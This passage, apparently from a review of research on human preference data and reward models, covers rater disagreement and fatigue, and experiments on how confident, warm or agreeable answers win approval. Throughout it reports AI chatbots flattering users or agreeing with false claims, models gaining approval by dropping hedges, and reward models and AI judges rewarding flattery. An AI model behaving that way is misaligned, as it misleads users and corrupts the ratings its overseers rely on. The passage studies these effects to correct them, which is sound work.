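They tested the idea on an Anthropic dataset in which raters chose the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the more harmless one in the other half. They did not tell the model which criterion each rater had used. In models trained on only one kind of comparison, the answers accounted for 89% (helpfulness) and 77% (harmlessness) of the variation in scores. In a model trained on both kinds, the figure fell to 53%, so the method had detected the missing variable.

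The researchers also tried scoring each answer by the bottom of its range instead of its average. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful response, an ordinary reward model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful response 25% of the time. The best version of scoring by the bottom of the range preferred it 13% of the time, but was two points less accurate than the ordinary model at judging helpfulness.

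The method would be less useful in the 60–40 case. The gap between the averages implied by those votes is only about a quarter of the combined spread, and the wrong answer still has the higher average. A wide spread also looks the same whether it comes from haste or from a real difference in values. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore recommend that people read the answers the method flags.

Zhang and colleagues improved the method by training on every annotator's label, including ties and the strength of each preference. Their version predicted preferences as accurately as an ordinary reward model. Given two pairs of responses from MultiPref, one that annotators agreed on and one they strongly disagreed on, it would identify the contested pair about 62% of the time. That is only modestly better than guessing, but ordinary reward models did worse than chance.

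### Giving raters sources, critiques and time

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study of fact-checking, has the best measurements of what helps raters. Raters judged whether sentences from the company's Gemini models were accurate. All of them could search the web, and some also saw material from an AI fact-checker.

On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least sure, raters without its help were right 69.3% of the time. Showing raters search results with quotations selected by the AI raised this to 73.3%. No other form of help, including the AI's reasoning, verdict and stated confidence, improved accuracy significantly. When raters saw the quotations, reasoning and verdict together, they were right 86% of the time where the AI was right, but did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong. Quotations alone helped when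 the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

This is a reason to be cautious about showing raters AI critiques, which are more like verdicts than quotations. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a model that criticizes other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than it did alone. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to it. A confident critique could then influence labels much as a confident answer can. Jain and colleagues also showed raters two opposing AI arguments about the same sentence. This avoided the excess trust but didn't improve accuracy either, perhaps because raters ignored both arguments.

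In a later round with more practised raters, unaided accuracy on the full set of 1,918 sentences was 82.7%, up from 75.1%. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full package of reasoning, verdict and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who adopts such a tool would have to keep testing it with their current raters.

Dividing the work between the AI and human raters was more accurate than using either alone. The AI alone was right about 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of unaided raters about 80.6%. When the AI decided the cases it was sure of and people voted on the rest, accuracy reached 89.3%, or 91.3% if those people saw the quotations. People then handled only about 15% of the sentences, which could leave more time for each. These figures are for judgements of factual accuracy, which have a right answer. The study didn't train a reward model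 on the improved labels.

There is little evidence that giving raters more time makes them more accurate, though the idea is intuitive. Jain and colleagues' raters completed about 25 sentences an hour in the first round and 13 in the later one, when they were more accurate. But by then they had also had more practice, and some were reading the AI's material, so we can't isolate the effect of going slower. In the 60–40 example, the right answer would win 51–49 if 11 of the hurried raters slowed down and changed their minds. More time also costs more, since doubling the time per label roughly halves the number of labels the same money buys.

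An "unsure" button is cheaper. If 21 of the 60 hurried raters used it, the right answer would win by 40 votes to 39. Adding such an option can change survey results dramatically, according to research that Ghafouri and colleagues cite. People no longer have to invent an opinion, but tired raters can also use the button to skip hard questions, where developers most need labels. Jain and colleagues gave their raters a "Can't confidently assess" button but asked them to try to avoid it.

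Raters who are confidently wrong won't press the button. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* reviews studies in which annotators' stated confidence was usually reliable and improved the combined labels, but it also reports the finding that unskilled people overrate themselves. The developer also has to use a training method that learns from ties instead of discarding them.

### Paying for consistency and assigning work by fatigue

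Repeated items show how consistent a rater is, and a company could base pay on the result. *How Humans Help LLMs* analyzes the economics of this approach. Comparing raters' answers with their own earlier answers avoids a problem with the usual method, in which an expert re-judges a sample of each rater's work. The expert may legitimately disagree with a rater on close calls, and these are so common that on three of the four datasets in the study, it would take 100 to 500 samples per person to tell a careful rater from a careless one.

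The study then compares two pay schemes. One gives a fixed bonus to raters whose consistency passes a threshold, and the other raises pay steadily with the share of consistent answers. Both leave the company somewhat worse off than if it could observe the rater's care directly. With n repeated items, this loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n) under the bonus and faster, in proportion to 1/n, under the second scheme. Quadrupling the repeats would therefore cut the loss to slightly less than half under the bonus and to a quarter under the second scheme.

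These results come from theory and simulation, and the researchers didn't pay any raters. Their analysis also assumes that a careless rater chooses at random. A real rater who wants the money can do better by always choosing the longer or more confident answer, which takes almost no reading and earns a perfect score for consistency. The scheme could therefore pay raters to use a shortcut that a model can learn to exploit. A safer version would include some pairs in which the confident answer is plainly wrong and also pay raters for getting those right.

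Another proposal is to give each item to the annotator who is least tired. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* simulated teams of 30 annotators who classified items such as images and wines. Each simulated annotator lost either 2 or 4 percentage points of accuracy after 50 labels, and the same amount again after every further 20. An assignment system that took account of mood and fatigue obtained more correct labels than one that used only past accuracy: 37% more with the 2-point loss and 42% more with the 4-point loss.

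This result is close to circular, because the system predicted the annotators' performance with the same fatigue rule that generated their mistakes. The thesis found no measurements on which to base the size of the effect. Using the system in practice would also require asking workers about their mood, or monitoring signals such as heart rate and pupil size, which the thesis suggests for future work. Many workers would reasonably object. A company could get some of the benefit by limiting session length, and it could show items in random order so that tired workers don't always rate the same topics.

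### Removing dissent or keeping it

Developers usually handle disagreement in labels they have already collected by taking a majority vote or deleting outliers, but both can remove legitimate minority views. Suppose 20% of people have good reason to prefer the less popular answer to a type of question. If the reward model learns from every vote, the gap between the two answers' scores is ln(80/20), or about 1.4. If the developer first reduces each panel of five raters to its majority choice, the less popular answer wins in only about 6% of panels, and the gap doubles to 2.8. The trained model will then treat the popular answer as much more widely preferred than it is, even though every rater was careful and every vote was counted correctly.

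Deleting contested items removes training data on the cases where people differ, so the reward model's scores for those cases are guesses. The original public release of HelpSteer2 left out items with high disagreement, so Zhang and colleagues had to restore them to study the disagreements.

The people a filter removes may also have a demographic trait in common. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate chatbot answers to prompts about gender. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. On a panel with one Black rater and four White raters, a rule that drops the outlying score could repeatedly discard the Black rater's judgments of emotional awareness.

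Ali and colleagues also compared ways of handling disagreement by training seven models on the resulting data. Keeping every rating reduced the models' toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a two-point one. This is the most direct evidence for keeping dissenting ratings, but the amount of training data is a likely confound and may explain part of the advantage. The items had about three ratings each, so keeping them all presumably gave the models about three times as many training examples as a single majority label per item. The two-point version also discarded every neutral rating. Lower toxicity doesn't show that the models represented minority views any better.

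Keeping every label has a drawback too, because in the 60–40 example it keeps the 60 hurried votes. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest deciding by the type of response. They would exclude or down-weight labels from people with no real opinion, reword the question where people made up a preference on the spot, and fix the task or screen the annotators where the task confused people. They would keep genuine preferences, including unpopular ones. This is sensible in principle, but a single label doesn't show which type of response it is.

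A developer could get some of the missing information by sending a sample of contested pairs back to the same raters, with sources and no time limit. If most of the hurried raters switch to the right answer, their first votes reflected haste, and the developer can safely give similar votes less weight. If a rater who preferred the shorter answer still prefers it, her vote belongs in the data, however few people share her preference. The developer could also record how long each label took, when in the session the rater gave it, and which sources she opened. Haste would then no longer be hidden context, and the developer could fit hurried and careful labels separately to see whether the scores differ.

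## Measuring what people reward when correctness is held fixed

Fitting hurried and careful labels separately can show that haste changes the scores, but not which features of an answer raters reward more when they hurry. To find that out, a developer has to change one feature, such as tone, while keeping the answer equally accurate, and see whether people prefer the new version.

### The basic experiment

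An experimenter takes an answer and writes a second version that makes the same claims more confidently, more warmly or at greater length. People choose between the two, or separate groups each rate one version. If most people choose the confident version, a reward model fitted to their choices will score it higher for its tone alone.

The advantage of a confident tone would do little harm if it only affected choices between equally good answers. The experimenter therefore also needs to have people choose between a hedged right answer and a confident wrong one, to measure how much accuracy they give up for the tone.

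Agreement is harder to isolate because agreeing with a false claim makes an answer less accurate. Experimenters can use questions with no right answer, or compare an answer that agrees with a false claim to one that gives an unwelcome correction.

The main experiments to date have varied the answers and not the raters' condition, so they are evidence about average exploitation.

### Why ordinary preference data cannot settle the matter

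Counting how often the confident answer won in the millions of existing preference labels can't show whether raters reward confidence itself, because confident answers may win by being better. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave nine models multiple-choice questions and prompted them to express their confidence. Answers in sure wording were right 53% of the time, and hedged answers 32%. Suppose a rater can always tell right from wrong, ignores tone, and tosses a coin when both answers are right or both are wrong. Shown one answer of each kind, with those accuracies, she would pick the sure one about 60% of the time, so her labels would wrongly suggest that she prefers confidence.

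Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, found a correlation of 0.68 between how assertive and how good people thought an answer was. They acknowledge that they can't tell which causes which. This is even harder to tell because they asked people how "assertive and persuasive" a response was, and a good answer ought to be persuasive.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and agreement with the user's beliefs. It then estimated how each feature affected people's choices with the others held fixed. No feature changed an answer's probability of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, but matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive. Truthfulness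 also made an answer more likely to be preferred. The analysis could adjust only for differences that GPT-4 identified, so agreeable answers could have had other merits.

A better approach is to separate deserved agreement from undeserved. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, did this with an AI judge that assessed whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer endorsed it. They examined Anthropic's dataset, Chatbot Arena (where users vote on answers from competing models) and Community Alignment (which recruited annotators in five countries). The two answers were usually equally agreeable. Where they differed, the figures imply that people preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and just over 52% in the third.

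Part of that preference was well founded. In Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, raters preferred the more agreeable answer by more than 14 percentage points when the user had made a valid factual claim. A preference for agreement is more worrying when the claim is invalid, and there the results vary by dataset. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, the margin was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in Anthropic's data, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer agreement. The Chatbot Arena figure still looks bad, but the two answers there usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also have written better, which only an experiment can rule out.

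### Early experiments on tone and agreement

In 2023, Hosking and colleagues ran such an experiment on tone. They gave five models a hidden instruction to sound either authoritative or cautious, and collected 1,500 answers to requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. One group of crowdworkers marked errors and another rated overall quality. The researchers then checked 300 answers themselves to estimate the true error rates.

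Crowdworkers marked factual errors in 2.2% of the assertive answers and 7.1% of the cautious ones, while the researchers found errors in 24.6% of the assertive answers and 12.5% of the cautious ones. The assertive answers therefore had errors about twice as often, yet crowdworkers marked errors in them less than a third as often. Crowdworkers had instructions to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they may have felt less need to when an answer sounded authoritative.

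The experiment didn't quite hold correctness fixed. The cautious instruction also produced shorter answers with fewer claims to get wrong, and the researchers had to exclude many refusals. The error rates from the researchers' own judgements are based on 60 answers or fewer for each tone, so changing a handful of those judgements would move the rates noticeably. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to explain that way. Tone had a milder effect on approval: assertive answers received slightly higher quality ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious answers received the lowest.

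Zhou and colleagues also found that the penalty for doubt mattered more than any bonus for certainty. In four datasets that developers had used to train an open reward model, hedges appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain" were also slightly more common in rejected texts. In direct comparisons, people chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than emphatic text. Raters seem to have preferred plain statements. These are again correlations, and raters may have had good reason to reject hedged answers, which tend to be wrong more often.

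In a trivia game, Zhou and colleagues removed that explanation. They showed 25 people questions about obscure capital cities together with only the opening words of a chatbot's reply, such as "I'm certain it's". The players had to decide whether to rely on the reply or look the answer up later. They relied on emphatic openings about 90% of the time, and on hedged ones about 10%. Plain openings did as well as emphatic ones. With no answer on the screen to judge, only the wording could have made the difference. A policy therefore doesn't need to boast to benefit from this bias, because leaving out its doubts works just as well. (Reward models tend to exaggerate such tastes: *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* describes how they magnify quirks in their training data, and *One Bias After Another* found that they penalize correct answers that express uncertainty.)

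To test whether people reward agreement, Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for comments. Five crowdworkers judged each pair of replies, choosing between one that agreed convincingly and one that corrected the user and explained why. They usually preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false.

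The comparison favoured the wrong answers because the researchers had selected each agreeable reply as the best of 4,096 attempts. The crowdworkers also had no internet access, and they were judging replies to someone else's misconception. The experiment therefore shows that a polished wrong answer can fool a third party. It doesn't measure how much more that answer would appeal to someone who already believed the error, which matters when users rate their own chats.

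### The gap between accuracy and approval

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) studied people who judged their own conversations. The study used four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. One had no special instructions, and an "objective" version was instructed to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful. A mildly sycophantic version affirmed the user before gently raising any concern, and a strongly sycophantic one never told users they were wrong.

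The four versions were about equally accurate on neutral exam questions, at 53–54%, but their results diverged on a test in which a simulated user keeps insisting on a wrong answer.

To measure approval, the study had 200 people in the United States each talk with one randomly assigned version about content moderation on social media, the four-day week and a ban on single-use plastics. Afterwards they rated the conversation on five-point scales. The table gives each version's rating advantage over the objective one, adjusted for the topic and for people's initial views.

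| Version | Accuracy under pressure | Respect | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – | – |
| Default | 59.6% | +0.78 | +0.64 |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | +0.71 | +0.47 |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | +0.81 | +0.52 |

People also trusted the default version more than the objective one, by about half a point. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly better than the default on any of these measures. Training on ratings like these would push a model from the objective style towards the default, but would do little to make it more sycophantic than that. The lack of a significant difference may be because the default was already quite agreeable, or because its average satisfaction score of 4.41 out of 5 left little room for improvement. With about 50 people per version, the study could also have missed small differences.

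Naveed and Fain measured accuracy on factual questions but approval in discussions of opinion, which had no right answer, so their results don't show that people prefer wrong answers. They also say they can't separate the effect of agreement from the effect of how the assistant expressed disagreement. Their prompts varied other traits too. They instructed the objective version to be brief, give little praise and admit uncertainty openly, and the sycophantic versions to be warm and express as little doubt as possible. People may have marked the objective version down for its curt manner, its hedging or its disagreement, and each would need a different remedy.

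In a second study, 198 other people used the four versions for feedback on two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one about noisy neighbours. Those with the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts on average, compared with about 7 for those with the mildly sycophantic version. An AI grader found no significant difference in the quality of the final emails across the four versions, but the task was easy and most participants considered themselves advanced writers.

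### Separating agreement from warmth

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, varied agreement and warmth separately. They took four Reddit disputes in which readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each of 804 participants imagined being the poster and read one reply, which either took the poster's side or agreed with the Reddit verdict. Half the replies used the casual tone of a close friend, and the rest sounded more like a machine.

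Participants rated the agreeable replies 9% higher in quality and were 13% more willing to use the AI again. Warmth didn't change their view of who was in the right, but it affected how they saw the AI and helped the critical replies more than the agreeable ones. This suggests that developers can recover some of the approval lost through honest criticism by making the AI word it more kindly.

In a live version, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives over eight rounds of chat. The gains in rated quality and willingness to return were again 9% and 13%. The comparison exaggerates the contrast a little, because the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", and many people would prefer almost any other response. The researchers had also asked for ambiguous conflicts, so some users may have been in the right.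 The Reddit disputes are better evidence, although they still rely on a crowd's judgement of who was wrong, which is not an established fact.

However, Naveed and Fain cite several recent studies in which greater agreement did not always increase trust. The effect depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed its agreement.

### Users' inflated confidence

An assistant can mislead people without saying anything false or praising them. Batista and Griffiths (2026) showed this with a classic puzzle in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*. They told 557 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a hidden rule. Over three rounds, each person proposed a rule, rated how likely it was to be correct, and received another example from a chatbot. The true rule was that all three numbers are even, but people often guess something narrower, such as "even numbers that go up by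 two".

Suppose the chatbot offers 8, 10, 12 to someone with that guess. The example also fits the true rule, but it seems to strongly support the narrow one. If the numbers run up to 100, there are 48 runs of three consecutive even numbers and 125,000 triples of even numbers. If the chatbot had drawn the example at random, a run would favour the narrow rule by about 2,600 to 1, and a rational person who assumed a random draw would become almost certain of that rule. But if the chatbot chose the example to match the guess, it would have fitted whatever the guess was, so it is no evidence that the guess is right. Batista and Griffiths prove that such examples leave a population of rational users no closer to the truth on average, while each user grows more confident.

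The experiment supported this. Among people who received random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule, and average confidence fell by 56.8 points on a 100-point scale as their first guesses failed. With an ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot, only 5.9% found it, and confidence rose by 5.4 points. With a chatbot told to confirm people's guesses, 8.4% found it, and confidence rose by 9.5 points. With a chatbot that praised people but had no instructions about examples, 11.8% found it, so enthusiasm alone doesn't account for the failure.

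The study shows why approval would be a poor guide. Every example the chatbot gave was valid, and users could not see which examples it had left out. The study isn't evidence about approval itself, because Batista and Griffiths didn't ask whether people liked the chatbot.

Some evidence also suggests that an AI's certainty makes people surer of their own choices, which would undermine dropping weak preferences. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made decisions with an AI's advice were more confident when the AI was more certain (about 5.9 against 5.6 on a seven-point scale). The correctness of the advice affected their confidence less. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) found that people who checked claims with explanations or search results were fairly confident even when they were wrong.

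### When confidence and detail are useful cues

People may be right to pay attention to style. Someone who can't check an answer needs another way to judge it, and knowledgeable sources usually sound surer and give more detail. Zhou and colleagues' trivia game supports this. In one version, the chatbot sounded sure only when it was right and hedged only when it was wrong, and players learned the result after each question. They made the right decision 97% of the time, though few could have answered the questions alone.

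A cue deserves trust only to the extent that it tracks accuracy. Suppose a model sounds confident in half its answers and is right in 80% of those, and hedges in the other half and is right in 50%. Raters who know this approve of 80% of the confident answers and 50% of the hedged ones, so their average approval is 65%, which matches the model's accuracy. Training then teaches the model to sound confident every time. If raters keep approving of 80% of confident answers, approval rises to 80% while accuracy stays at 65%. The raters' preference for confident answers was reasonable at first, but it became exploitable because the model could change its tone without improving its answers.

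For some models, stated confidence was a poor cue to begin with. *Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* tested 12 older models, including GPT-4o. Their stated confidence averaged 76.1% when they were right and 74.4% when they were wrong, so a doctor would learn almost nothing from it about whether an answer was correct.

People are also slow to withdraw their trust. In another version of the trivia game, the chatbot gave five confident wrong answers in the first 20 questions and was perfectly calibrated for the remaining 30. Players saw the result of each decision but still made only 86% of the later ones correctly. When the chatbot had started out too hesitant, they recovered to 98%. Annotators seldom learn which of two answers was right, so they have even less chance to correct their habits.

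Detail is most useful when it gives people something to check. *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026) asked 210 people to judge an AI's moves in a puzzle where only 36% of its placements were correct. After a generic message, they accepted 78.3% of the wrong moves. More detailed messages reduced this to 57.1%, and hedged ones to 36.4%, which was close to the 30.1% for people who could see the board. But hedged messages also made the moves seem less correct, with an average rating of 56 out of 100, compared with 78 for generic messages. Although the lower ratings were closer to the truth, a developer who used the ratings as a reward would train the model to send generic messages.

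Extra length by itself can have the opposite effect. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) kept models' answers the same and varied the length and certainty of the explanations. Longer explanations made people more confident that an answer was right, even when the extra words didn't make it more accurate. Many of the questions were too specialized for the participants to judge, and annotators now review much expert work that is too specialized for them as well. But Hosking and colleagues found that quality ratings fell once long answers became repetitive.

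A preference for warmth is easier to defend, because people can reasonably want kindness for its own sake. Choosing the kinder of two equally accurate answers sacrifices no accuracy. The preference becomes a problem when it can lead raters to choose a warm answer that omits a correction the person needed. Agreeing with a user who is right is reasonable, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that rewarding agreement in a dataset full of valid claims may still teach a model to agree in general. They recommend checking how often the data reward agreement with valid and invalid claims, and rebalancing the examples before training.

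The remedy for a misleadingly confident tone is to match it to the model's internal confidence in its answer. When Steyvers and colleagues did this with the model's explanations, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Rewarding the model for sounding sure would undo this improvement, unless the model was also penalized for sounding sure when it was wrong.

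## Testing and correcting the reward model

People's preference for confident, warm or agreeable answers affects the policy through the reward model, which may reproduce, exaggerate or even reverse that preference. Developers therefore have to test the reward model separately. This is easier than testing people, because a reward model gives the same answer the same score every time and can score thousands of answers for little money.

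### Rewriting an answer and comparing the scores

A counterfactual test repeats the basic experiment with a reward model in place of people. It changes one feature of an answer and checks whether the score changes. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested five features this way in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

To test whether the reward model favours jargon, the researchers had a language model rewrite an ordinary answer with more technical terms. A rewrite may also tidy the grammar or smooth the prose, and the reward model could favour it for that reason. So they had the language model rewrite the jargon-filled version back into plainer language, and compared the two rewrites instead of using the original. The reward model scored both versions. Three people also read them and either chose one or said they saw no difference.

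With 100 such pairs for each feature, the researchers calculated two rates:

skew = share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature scores higher

miscalibration rate = share of pairs in which the reward model's choice differs from the human majority's

(This kind of miscalibration has nothing to do with whether a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy.)

A high skew isn't a flaw if people have the same preference, and a reward model can have the same skew as people but still disagree with them. Suppose people choose the flattering version in 50 of 100 pairs, and the reward model chooses it only in the other 50. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree about every pair, so the miscalibration rate is 100%.

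Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the test to four reward models trained on the same public collection of preference data. The models' scores favored lists about as much as people did, and differed from people's choices on only about 15% of those pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they differed more than half the time. The vagueness result is the most serious, because the questions were about research papers and called for specific answers. Across all five features, the models' scores went against the human majority in 39.4% of pairs.

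The features' average correlation was +0.36 with the reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices, but the difference in sign seems more important because it means that, on average, the reward model favoured these features while people slightly avoided them.

These measures can make a weak preference look strong, because they record only which version scored higher. In a sample of the training data, when only one of two answers used jargon, raters chose that answer 54.4% of the time. A reward model that learned exactly this preference would add ln(54.4/45.6), or about 0.18 points, to the score of the version with jargon. If the versions were otherwise equal, the one with jargon would win every comparison and the skew would be 100%. Developers should therefore also measure the score gap, which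 determines how much reward a model gains in training by using the feature.

Jargon may also have been a useful cue in the original data, as confidence and detail can be, but it was not useful after the experimenters added it to answers without adding any knowledge.

### AI judges and flattery

On sycophancy, the reward models chose the flattering version about as often as people did, which was about 50% of the time. The AI judges GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose it about 75–85% of the time. Replacing human raters with one of these judges, perhaps to avoid the effects of fatigue and mood, would have made the preference for flattery worse.

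All three judges are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones. The rewrites mostly added praise and enthusiasm, such as a compliment on the user's "insightful question", so the test measures whether judges favor flattery, not whether they endorse false claims.

The direction of a bias can differ from one model to the next. In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) removed features such as an affirmative tone from answers that had them. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the affirmative tone in about 89% of pairs, while a reward model called ArmoRM preferred it in 28.5%. Developers can't assume that their own reward model has the bias that others have reported.

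The same researchers measured how little biased data it takes to create a preference. A reward model they trained on data without lists chose the version with a list 51% of the time. When they added pairs that always favoured the list, amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. The same proportion of pairs favouring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

This makes it more plausible that a small group of tired or distressed raters could affect a reward model, if their judgments are all biased in the same direction. But the added pairs differed only in formatting, so formatting was all the reward model could learn from them. Tired raters compare answers that differ in many ways, so their bias would be harder for the model to learn.

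### Estimating the effect of a feature without rewriting

When rewriting answers is impractical, researchers can estimate each feature's effect from existing ones. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label Anthropic's 160,800 preference pairs for 19 features. They used regression to estimate how much each feature added to a reward model's score, with the others held constant. Eloquence added 0.81 points and harmlessness added 2.09, on a scale that ran from about −8.5 to 6.2.

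Before training on these pairs, an earlier version of the reward model gave eloquence a bonus of 1.40 and harmlessness a penalty of 0.85. Training on human preferences therefore made the model less dependent on eloquence, evidently because the labels contained enough information about substance to offset some of the effect of style.

The trained reward model still disagreed with the human choice in 26% of the pairs, and rewriting answers in a more positive tone often made the disagreement worse. Some of these disagreements may be due to raters' mistakes. In pairs where the reward model had disagreed with the rater both before and after training, GPT-4 Turbo agreed with the rater only 34% of the time. This is a reason to re-examine such labels before correcting the reward model to fit them, although the two models could both be wrong if they share a bias.

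### Retraining on rewritten answers

Bharadwaj and colleagues also used their rewrites to correct the reward models through counterfactual data augmentation. They started with pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, then had GPT-4o add it to the answer that raters had rejected. Each new training pair contained the original preferred answer and a more flattering, vaguer or wordier version of the rejected one. They fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs, along with ordinary comparisons from Chatbot Arena.

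The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average difference between the models' skew and people's fell from 20.5 to 10 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, barely changed. Most of the improvement came from vagueness, where miscalibration fell by 22.8 points, and jargon, where it fell by 17.1. For length, it fell by only 3.4 points.

For lists and sycophancy, however, the correction slightly increased miscalibration, from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy. Before the correction, the reward models' preference for lists had matched people's and their preference for sycophancy had been a little weaker, so there was no excess to remove.

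The design of the new pairs probably contributed. They were meant to make the reward model ignore the feature, but because it appears only in rejected answers, they train the model to penalize it. A safer dataset would also include pairs in which the preferred answer happens to use a list or begin with a kind word.

### Hedging and length in newer reward models

Confidence and agreement are the features that matter most for raters' uncertainty. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested both, along with length, in five reward models. One was an older model based on DeBERTa, and the other four were among the best available, including the top model on the RewardBench2 leaderboard.

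To test hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. They argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the four possible versions in this order:

plain right answer ≥ hedged right answer ≥ hedged wrong answer ≥ plain wrong answer

A reward model can reasonably rank a hedged right answer below a plain right one, because the doubt makes it less useful, but it should still rank the hedged right answer above a wrong one. In the tests, the models often failed to do this. When the right answer was hedged, their accuracy at choosing it over a plain wrong answer fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. On school mathematics questions, the leaderboard's top model chose the hedged right answer only 26.5% of the time.

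To test length, the researchers had a language model expand correct solutions to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to an average of 477. The table shows how often each reward model scored the right solution above a wrong one of ordinary length, and how much accuracy it lost because of hedging.

| Reward model | Short right solution | Long right solution | Loss from hedging (points) |
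|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 |

The older model couldn't distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of similar length, so its 83.7% reflects a preference for long answers, not mathematical skill. The newer models have the opposite bias, and Fein and colleagues suggest that their developers overcorrected when they curated the training data to remove the preference for length. A reader might well dislike a correct solution padded to almost three times its length, but shouldn't prefer an incorrect one.

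An earlier forum post, *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders*, traced the penalty for expressing doubt to a component inside an older reward model that was active when an answer contained "I don't know". Removing the component raised one answer's score from 4.79 to 6.02. A commenter then counted the phrase in the training data. In 395 pairs, only one of the two answers contained it, and raters rejected that answer in 230 of them (about 58%), a fairly mild preference.

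### Projecting out a direction

Fein and colleagues corrected the hedging and length biases without retraining the reward models, using a technique called null-space projection. A reward model converts an answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, and usually computes the score as a weighted sum of them. If hedging always shifts the activations in the same direction, developers can remove that shift before the model computes the score.

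They find the direction by averaging the activations for hedged answers and subtracting the average for the same answers without the hedge. Dividing the result by its length gives a direction p of length one. For an answer with activations h, the correction is

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

The product p · h measures how far the answer lies along the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that to remove. Setting α = 1 removes all of it, because p · h′ = p · h − (p · h)(p · p) = 0.

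Suppose the reward model has only two activations, the first for correctness and the second for hedging. It multiplies the first by 1 and the second by −1.5, then adds the results. The average of the two hedged answers below is (0.5, 1) and the average of the two plain ones is (0.5, 0), so p = (0, 1). The projection sets the second activation to zero.

| Answer | Activations | Score before | Score after |
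|---|---|---|---|
| Plain right | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Hedged right | (1, 1) | −0.5 | 1 |
| Plain wrong | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Hedged wrong | (0, 1) | −1.5 | 0 |

Before the correction, the hedged right answer scores below the plain wrong one. Afterwards both right answers beat both wrong ones.

The projection nearly eliminated the loss from hedging in all five real models, reducing it to 1.8 points or less. The long correct solutions also did better with the newer models, rising from 56.2% to 75.5% with AllenAI's, for example. With the older model, they fell from 83.7% to 46.6%, as expected if that model was rewarding only length.

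In the two-number example, the corrected model gives hedged and plain answers the same score. The real corrected models did better. When a reward model had ranked the right answer above the wrong one, it usually still scored the plain version higher, and when it had ranked them wrongly, it usually scored the hedged version higher. The projection seems to have removed a uniform penalty on hedging while leaving some information about when hedging was appropriate.

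Average accuracy on RewardBench2 stayed at 70.1% after the hedging correction and fell to 69.3% after the length correction. Fein and colleagues accept any loss under 5 points. That margin is generous, since the five leading models are spread over just 5 points, but the actual losses were much smaller.

### Why agreement is harder to remove

To test for sycophancy, the researchers added a user's suggested answer to each question, such as "I think the answer is" followed by one of the options. They used only questions that the reward model had got right without any suggestion. When the user suggested a wrong answer, the five models switched to it between 24% and 63% of the time.

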